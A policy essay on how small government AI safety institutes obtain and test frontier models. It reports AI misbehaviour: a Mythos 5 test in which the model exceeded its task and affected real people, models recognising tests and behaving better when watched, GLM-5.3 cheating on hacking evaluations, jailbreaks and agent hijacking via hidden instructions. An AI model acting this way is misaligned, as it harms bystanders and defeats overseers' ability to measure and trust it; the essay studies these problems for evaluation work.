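Testing without safeguards can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK test of Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident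 on 4 August and has since dropped the practice. If this can happen to a team with more than a hundred technical staff, a developer has good reason to ask a team of seven how it would contain the model. Good containment is another fixed cost that a small institute has to pay before its first test.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but developers often show customers only a summary. With the full text, an evaluator can look for signs that a model failed because the task was too hard, because it gave up, or because it identified the task as a possible test. After the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of all nine runs to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. The UK institute published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's. Neither organisation could have assessed alignment from a count of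 failed runs. But written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what drives a model's behaviour, and a model may behave better than usual when it identifies a possible test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

The deepest access is to a developer's internal documents and staff, which lets an evaluator learn how the company trained a model, how its own employees use it and what its monitoring has caught. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Tests on the finished model may not settle this, but training records could. An evaluator still can't be sure that the records are complete, because the developer chooses what to hand over. Even the UK institute, which is the best funded,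 gets no information about training.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

METR, an American non-profit, has read documents of this kind at Anthropic. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. In the misalignment chapter of the August 2026 report, it makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company could probably limit the harm from faults it knows about.

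*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR in October. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

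Examples withheld from the public version changed their view of one important point, leading them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could have checked its logic, but would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Missing evidence can also make a developer's case look worse than it is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument Anthropic had made in its February report about the danger of models automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but evidence from outside the report changed its mind.

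Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, sharing the private report and a large amount of other internal data. METR published the results in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A government would want to know this and could hardly learn it by testing a chatbot.

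In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and state whether its findings depended on that material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw all of it were unsure what it meant.

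This trade-off might suit a government institute better than it suits METR, because a minister with the right clearance could see the secret evidence if the developer agreed. But an institute whose influence comes mainly from what it publishes would gain less.

Deep access also requires staff. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A similar arrangement with one developer could occupy nearly all of a Canadian team of seven. Reading a report takes far less staff time. METR's October review had three contributors, who described it as relatively lightweight, and a small institute could do something similar if a developer sent it the internal version of its report.

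### Agreements, contracts and laws

Access usually starts with a developer's voluntary agreement to provide it. At Bletchley, eight major developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before launch. A year later, the institute had run into difficulties getting access to the models, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. The US institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST still assigns the US institute's successor to make voluntary agreements with developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security.

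Companies have since made broader promises, but these don't necessarily help governments' own testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has so far chosen METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A developer that already has outside evaluators it likes may see less need for a small foreign institute.

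Research contracts can be more exact than promises, because they can specify who may publish, who owns the results and how each side protects the other's secrets. The US centre has signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. An institute could sign a similar agreement with a developer, though the OpenMined one doesn't oblige any AI company to hand over a model.

Memoranda of understanding are usually looser. Canada's institute has one with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the memorandum's purpose as safety research and testing, and mentions neither early access nor a right to publish. Before the institute opened, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that testing takes a startup's time and resources, so a startup is more likely to take part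 if the tests cover things its customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. She also wanted institutes to share what they know about threats to startups' technology. A small institute can offer all of this, but the models that alarmed governments in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Singapore has signed memoranda with larger companies. Its June 2026 memorandum with Microsoft covers ways to test frontier models and the exchange of good practice (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety*). In October, Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Singapore's organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programme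 for cybersecurity work, as organisations elsewhere can.

The EU can require access by law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

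The Act applies to models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market, which is when institutes most want access. If a developer keeps a powerful model to itself, or offers it only in America, the AI Office may have little it can inspect.

### Mythos and the American veto

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. An institute therefore couldn't buy access or download the weights. The UK institute got access for safety testing, but The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States did. That excluded the EU's AI Office. Its enforcement powers were still four months away and might not have covered a model that Anthropic had kept off general sale.

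The American government then took a larger role in deciding who could use such models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government also temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

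In September the restrictions began to affect the UK institute. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, so the institute did not get it. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute would reportedly not get those either. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and justified the policy by saying "they're American companies".

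The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the UK institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The UK institute's loss of access seems to have been brief, but it suggests that a larger budget does not guarantee reliable access. The institute still had its money, experts and connections, but it lost access because another government objected. American agencies got priority, although the US centre's annual budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

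| Government | How it gets access | Early access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary agreements | Yes, including Mythos Preview; interrupted in September 2026, permitted again in October |
| US | Voluntary agreements and White House requests | Yes, but uneven between agencies |
| EU | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Not to Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Canada | Memorandum with Cohere; partnership with the UK | None reported |
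| Singapore | Memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic | None from Anthropic as of October 2026 |
| Australia, Japan, South Korea | — | None reported |

"None reported" does not rule out private arrangements. But press accounts of the September request name only the British institute, which would be odd if Anthropic or OpenAI had also been sending unreleased models to the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Australia or Canada.

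Singapore's case suggests that commercial ties don't bring early access. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Singapore also ranks second among 121 countries in per-capita use of Anthropic's models, and more than 1,500 of its government technology staff use the company's coding tool. Anthropic opened an office there on the day it signed the memorandum, but the government got no priority access.

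### What the UK offered, and what a small institute can offer

Companies rarely explain why they give some governments access to their models and not others, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. The UK institute's most obvious attraction is its staff, who provide developers with expert testing at British taxpayers' expense. Its red team has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and a company would want to know about such faults.

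Discretion probably matters too, because a company sharing a model that can break into networks needs to trust the recipient to keep it secure. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the country's security services. Speed also helps, since a developer is more likely to wait a few days for results than a few months.

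The institute also had support at the top of government from the start. Sunak dealt with the heads of the AI companies in person, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advised his successor Keir Starmer on AI. But the institute still had trouble getting access in 2024, after the Bletchley promises, so political backing was not enough.

Security clearance is probably the easiest of these for a small institute to match, because most governments already have a system for vetting staff. Canada also has the advantage of belonging to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to share sensitive information through the alliance and to explore staff exchanges. If the developer agreed, a Canadian on loan to London might be able to work on a model that the developer would not send to Ottawa.

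A small institute can realistically be skilled and fast only if it specialises. Political backing costs little money but may not achieve much. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed an international call for control of frontier models in September 2026, but that gives developers no obvious reason to cooperate with Canada's institute.

Hemmadi reported in 2024 that leading companies were pushing the institutes to work together so that they wouldn't have to submit their models to each one. A small institute that asks for the same general access as the UK is therefore likely to be refused. It has a better chance if it brings a finished test that the larger institutes lack, asks for a few days with one model, and can explain exactly how it will keep that model secure.

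### Depending on the companies under test

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. He compared this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison is badly wrong because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

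A government institute avoids part of this problem because taxpayers fund it and it can set strict conflict-of-interest rules. But it can still lose access to models at any time. Staff who publish harsh findings about one model have to wonder whether they will get access to the next, and outsiders can't tell whether they toned down a conclusion for that reason. The UK institute published an embarrassing report about its own test of Mythos 5, which is some evidence that it doesn't tone down its conclusions, but outsiders can't rule it out because the institute keeps so much of its other work private.

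Better terms would reduce an institute's dependence on the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no veto over METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which they took part. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but didn't use it. Under the later arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions, but METR can disclose that they were made. At almost no cost, a small institute could ask that companies have no veto over its conclusions and that it be allowed to reveal when a company has removed evidence.

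A law would go further by penalising refusal, but it would not supply people able to use the access. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Somebody has to know which documents to demand and notice when one is missing. The AI Office has the strongest legal position of any body in the table, yet it pays METR to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR's own access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent.

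I think the objection about dependence is right, but that a small country still shouldn't start with a law. A developer could respond by keeping a new model out of a small market, while withholding it from the EU would be much more costly. A few people who can run a good test or critique a risk report would be useful now under voluntary access, and they would also be needed under any later law.

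## Testing models

A good test of an AI model can take months to build and only a few days to run. The UK institute spent five months building its latest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in every attempt, at a median cost of US$168 per run. Any small institute can pay for a run at that price, but whether it can spare five months to build a test depends on how much of the work it can borrow and how long the finished test stays useful.

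### One evaluation from start to finish

"The Last Ones", a test the UK's AI Security Institute used in spring 2026, is a good example of how an evaluation works. The institute has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model that does well at these might still be unable to keep up a long attack across a whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the institute used "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model could do this.

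The institute's engineers built a simulated company network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Counting steps gives models partial credit. A pass-or-fail test would have hidden a lot of progress, because every model before April 2026 would have scored zero. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the exercise, reports that with equal budgets, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

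The engineers also needed to estimate how long the attack would take a person, for comparison. The institute's April post gives 20 hours for the whole attack, while the paper gives 14 hours for an expert. Such estimates are rough because timing real experts is slow and expensive. For its separate set of shorter hacking tasks, the institute timed people on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

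The engineers connected each model to a scaffold that let it run commands and read the results, and limited each run to 100 million tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, because it might succeed with more tokens.

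A model can behave differently each time it runs, so the institute ran Mythos Preview ten times. It completed the attack in three of those runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten runs is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten runs, with an interval of about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap so much that chance alone could explain the rise. An evaluator needs around 40 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. The newer version also solved a second simulation that the earlier one had failed, which is separate evidence that it was stronger.

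That second simulation, "Cooling Tower", also shows why evaluators look at where a model fails. It was meant to measure how well a model can attack industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Readers who saw only the score might have been reassured that the model was weak at attacking those systems.

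The institute's published conclusion was only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

### Borrowing the machinery

Much of this procedure is the same for any risk. Somebody has to send tasks to the model, connect its tools, keep it in a closed environment, score the results and store the transcripts. The AI Security Institute wrote open-source software for this, called Inspect, which anyone can use and adapt. An evaluator supplies the tasks and a scoring rule, and can then run the same test on many models.

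The US centre's reports, published under its old name, CAISI, show how another government benefits from Inspect. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using Inspect's built-in agent, a simple program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. For a later test, it used a ready-made Inspect version of a science benchmark and rebuilt a university team's hacking benchmark to run in Inspect.

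If Inspect saves a small institute a year of one engineer's work, that is worth about US$454,000 at IFP's rates, or 6% of the Canadian institute's original annual budget. The UK pays to develop it once, and every other institute can save a similar amount. Other free testing software exists, so the saving may be only months of work. A bug in the shared tool could also distort several countries' results at once.

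Inspect doesn't provide secure computers, secret test questions or people to read transcripts. But computing can be cheap. In another project, the AI Security Institute found that a frontier model could uncover a serious weakness in a shared computing system for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project, which compared several models, used less than £1,000.

### Zero Energy

After April the institute needed a harder network, so it built Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover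 a way in that the builders had not planned.

The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost US$168, compared with 42.6 hours and US$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines was the duration of the fastest single run, which cost about US$50.

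With 12 successes in 12 runs, the statistical uncertainty is fairly small, and the test conditions matter more. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the figures don't show what a member of the public could do with the model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards.

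The institute also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that the models had no login details but in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access, a sensible precaution after the incident with Mythos 5.

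Other limitations may have caused the tests to understate the models' abilities. A larger budget, better software around the model or a skilled human guiding it might have improved the results, so the institute describes its findings as a floor.

Irregular, a private testing company, had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but could not break into fully hardened targets. The institute's set-up mistake might explain part of the difference, and so might its long runs, whose median length for this model was almost two days. A government deciding how urgently to strengthen its own networks would want to know which explanation is right, and that would take a further test.

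The effect of the Zero Energy test is harder to establish. Constantin dates the institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release. On 17 November, OpenAI published its own assessment, which rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", the company's highest level. OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on risky help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. The institute's findings may have influenced those decisions, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and OpenAI had its own test results.

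### How long a test stays useful

IFP's budget for the US centre assumes that finished tests will last for many years. The UK institute's experience with hacking tests contradicts this. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Mythos Preview also completed two other tests, The Last Ones in April 2026 and Cooling Tower in May. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that scores on its set of shorter tasks were close to the ceiling by then. Models solved another test, Zero Energy, the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected that test to last much longer.

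The institute's own trend line gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to build a test that lasts. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a test with tasks *k* times as long as current models can manage would last about:

useful life ≈ 4.7 months × log₂(*k*)

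A test with tasks eight times too long for current models would last 14 months. To last five years, it would need tasks about 7,000 times too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability, so a five-year test built for that model would have needed tasks that take an expert about 1,900 hours, or roughly a working year. Nobody could check such a test against real people at reasonable cost.

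The institute warns that its trend may not continue. The trend is based on a small number of models, and only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, so the estimate of useful life is more likely to be too long than too short.

The shorter a test's useful life, the more it costs per year. If five people spend five months building a test, it costs about US$950,000 at IFP's rates. Spread over five years, that is US$190,000 a year, which a small institute can manage. If the test lasts only six months and the institute keeps replacing it, the cost rises to US$1.9 million a year, more than half of what Canada has left after CIFAR's reported share. The UK institute can afford this, though even it had to start again several times in 2026.

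IFP is partly right, because a test that no longer challenges the best models can still measure weaker ones. ExploitBench, a public benchmark made by university researchers, scores how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so it can't separate models at or above that level. But when the US centre used it in July, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored only 21%, so the benchmark should remain useful for testing open-weight models for some time.

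Evaluators can also design tests that are cheap to renew. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. New flaws appear constantly, so the questions don't run out. A small team would do better to look for a subject with a steady supply of new questions than to build its own elaborate simulation. If it needs a simulation, it could ask the UK to share an old one.

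### Chinese models that anyone can download

Much of the US centre's published work is on open-weight models from China, which it runs on rented servers without needing the developers' permission. A small institute can afford this kind of testing, since the Institute for Progress puts the centre's own funding for 2026 at only about US$15 million.

| Model | Released | Assessment | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
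| Several DeepSeek models | — | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Tested the same month | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | — | Tested in April 2026, published 1 May | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Published 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
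| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | Published 17 September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

CAISI first assessed several DeepSeek models, and every finding it summarised was unfavourable. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contains the clearest evidence of what an independent tester can add. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it had the results, and it included tests with non-public questions.

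To compare models across many benchmarks, the centre borrows a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability of solving the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre uses all the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which covers chance variation in the results but not the possibility that the benchmarks are a poor sample of real work.

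The gap between the two models was much wider on the centre's secret questions than on public ones. On a public software engineering benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private software test that the centre wrote, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been trained on the public questions or similar ones, or PortBench may measure a different skill. Either way, a buyer who relied on the public score would probably have thought the two models were closer than they were.

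CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities matched those of an American model released about six months earlier. In hacking, the gap was only about four months. The centre first reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. Without these steps, a poor set-up could have made the model look weaker than it was.

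Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The US centre published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, which is fast for a government but too late to affect the release. Such a report is mainly useful to people deciding whether to use the model, or how quickly to prepare for criminals using it.

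The American government has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is good protection against this bias. The centre also published results that didn't suit American companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Still, an institute in a third country could usefully check such findings, especially before its own government bans or buys a model because of them.

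### Safeguard testing and the fixes that followed

Safeguard testing measures whether a model refuses requests its developer wants it to refuse, and how hard those refusals are to get past. To test GLM-5.2, the US centre wrote 30 requests for help with clearly malicious hacking. It submitted them first as written, then with the most effective of 30 publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals. It also scored how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model may comply and still give a useless answer.

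GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved similar work without an openly malicious purpose. An institute that had used only the first set of requests would have reported much stronger safeguards. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models the centre tested.

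When an institute finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, it can report the weakness privately and the developer can repair it for every user. This makes safeguard testing one of the few activities where an institute can show a direct effect. Finding a weakness in an open-weight model may not lead to a fix, however, because people who run their own copies can get around the safeguards anyway, as NIST (2026) notes.

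The best examples come from developers' own statements. In September 2025 OpenAI said the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have exploited them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report. It also said the UK institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's protection against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes. The same month, Anthropic said testing by the two institutes had exposed a weakness serious enough that the company redesigned part of its safeguards.

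These cases are the strongest evidence that testing by any institute has made a product safer, because the developer named the institute, confirmed the fault and repaired it. The OpenAI case is especially encouraging for small institutes because the US centre is itself small. The company's staff might have found the same flaws later, but such flaws can do harm every day until they are fixed.

More recent evidence is less specific. The head of the UK institute's red team told the New York Times, in the report that The Star reprinted, that companies strengthen their systems with his team, but he didn't describe a particular fix. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's improved resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques, and cites internal and external testing as evidence. The company also retests new models against jailbreaks that earlier testing uncovered,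 so one good report can affect later models too. On one set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, OpenAI found that refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither OpenAI account names a government institute, and both link the gains to new training techniques, so they are weak evidence that the institutes' reports made a difference.

At almost no cost, a small institute could get better evidence of whether its reports lead to changes. As part of a testing agreement, it could ask the developer to confirm in writing which reports did, and to allow publication once the fix is in place. It should then repeat its test, because a developer may block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness.

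### When models recognise tests, or cheat

Evaluators assume that a model's behaviour in a test resembles its behaviour elsewhere. That assumption may not hold if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or if it reaches the right answer without using the skill the test was meant to measure.

Cheating, such as looking up a published solution or exploiting a fault in the scoring program, is easier to detect. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the private evaluator Irregular found GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some correct answers and broken instructions in its hacking tests. The US centre has published a research post on the problem, which NIST lists as "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Reading transcripts and keeping questions secret both help, but they take staff time, and long runs produce too much text for anyone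 to read in full. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, for example, used 73 million tokens. A team that reads only a sample, or uses another AI model to search for suspicious passages, will miss some cases.

Test recognition is harder to deal with because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The UK institute studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, but evaluators have no reliable way to rule this out.

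The possibility that a model recognises a test affects some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, whether or not it identified the network as a simulation. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may have held back or given up. Findings about good behaviour are the weakest. A model that refuses a dangerous request, or doesn't undermine its operators, may be behaving well only because the situation looks like a test.

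A small institute can therefore report with some confidence that a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard failed. It shouldn't certify a model as safe because the model passed its tests, even if a minister would like it to. Before reporting even a positive result, it should check whether the model cheated or benefited from an advantage that the testers created by accident, as with Zero Energy's set-up mistake.

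### What small institutes have tested themselves

Little has been published about tests by institutes the size of Canada's. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the subjects of the government's own 13 projects, but no results. Canada also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual exercise led by Singapore and the UK. The lack of results is not proof of failure, because Canada's institute has had little time and research projects often take more than a year, but nobody can yet judge the quality of its work.

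Japan's institute has gone further into frontier testing. On 30 October 2026 it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The US centre had published its own assessment six weeks earlier, and Anthropic had also published one by then. In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Irregular tested the model as well, and had already covered the previous version in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

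At least four organisations tested the same model for much the same danger within about two and a half months of its announcement. Repetition has some value. Japanese officials may trust a Japanese result more, because Anthropic sells competing models and the US government has its own reasons to warn about Chinese technology. The work also trains staff who will be needed when a more dangerous model appears. But the world would learn very little from a fifth hacking test of GLM-5.3 by Canada or Australia.

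Testing models in local languages is a better opportunity. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu, and a developer in San Francisco has few people who would notice. Local law offers a similar opportunity. A chatbot that gives sound advice about contracts in Ontario could be wrong about them in Québec, which has a civil code, and foreign institutes are unlikely to check.

Such tests are also cheap. Suppose an institute writes 200 questions in one language and asks three public models each question five times, which produces 3,000 answers. If a fluent reviewer needs five minutes per answer, the review takes 250 hours, or less than seven weeks of one person's work. The institute needs no secure room or special access, and it can update the questions when the law changes. A developer may not care much about a small market, but the institute's own government can use the results when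 it decides which model to buy.

The case for work on deepfake detection, which Canada has begun, is more mixed. Universities and companies already build detectors, so building another would probably repeat their work, and a test based on last year's fakes will become outdated as image and voice generators improve. An institute would be more useful if it compared the detectors its country's courts and police use, on recordings in the languages and accents they encounter, because they need an assessment from someone who isn't selling a product.

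Local uses of AI agents may be the most neglected subject for testing. When a tax office or hospital gives an agent access to its email and records, the danger depends on the agent's permissions and software as well as the model. An outsider might hide instructions in a document to make the agent work against its owner, which researchers call hijacking. The US centre has a private test for hijacking, set in a simulated office. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but some attacks that the centre's automated system tailored to the model succeeded. Neither the model's developer nor the US centre will test how a Canadian hospital has configured its agent.

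NIST lists an agreement under which the US centre will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. A small institute could do the same for a few important systems each year. It would have the access it needs because the government is the customer. If an agency delayed or changed a purchase after a failed test, that would be clear evidence that the institute's work had made a difference.

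## Joint testing and the international network

Safety institutes test models together, compare methods and publish guidance through their international network (the Network). Joint testing appeals to small institutes because most of the cost of a good test comes from building it, and ten governments could split that cost. Canada has belonged to the Network from the start, and its researchers have found faults in joint tests that few others spoke the right languages to notice. But published records don't show them running a model in any of those tests.

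### How the Network works

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The founding statement set no specific goals and only suggested that members might coordinate research, share resources and develop evaluations together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report written just before the meeting by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

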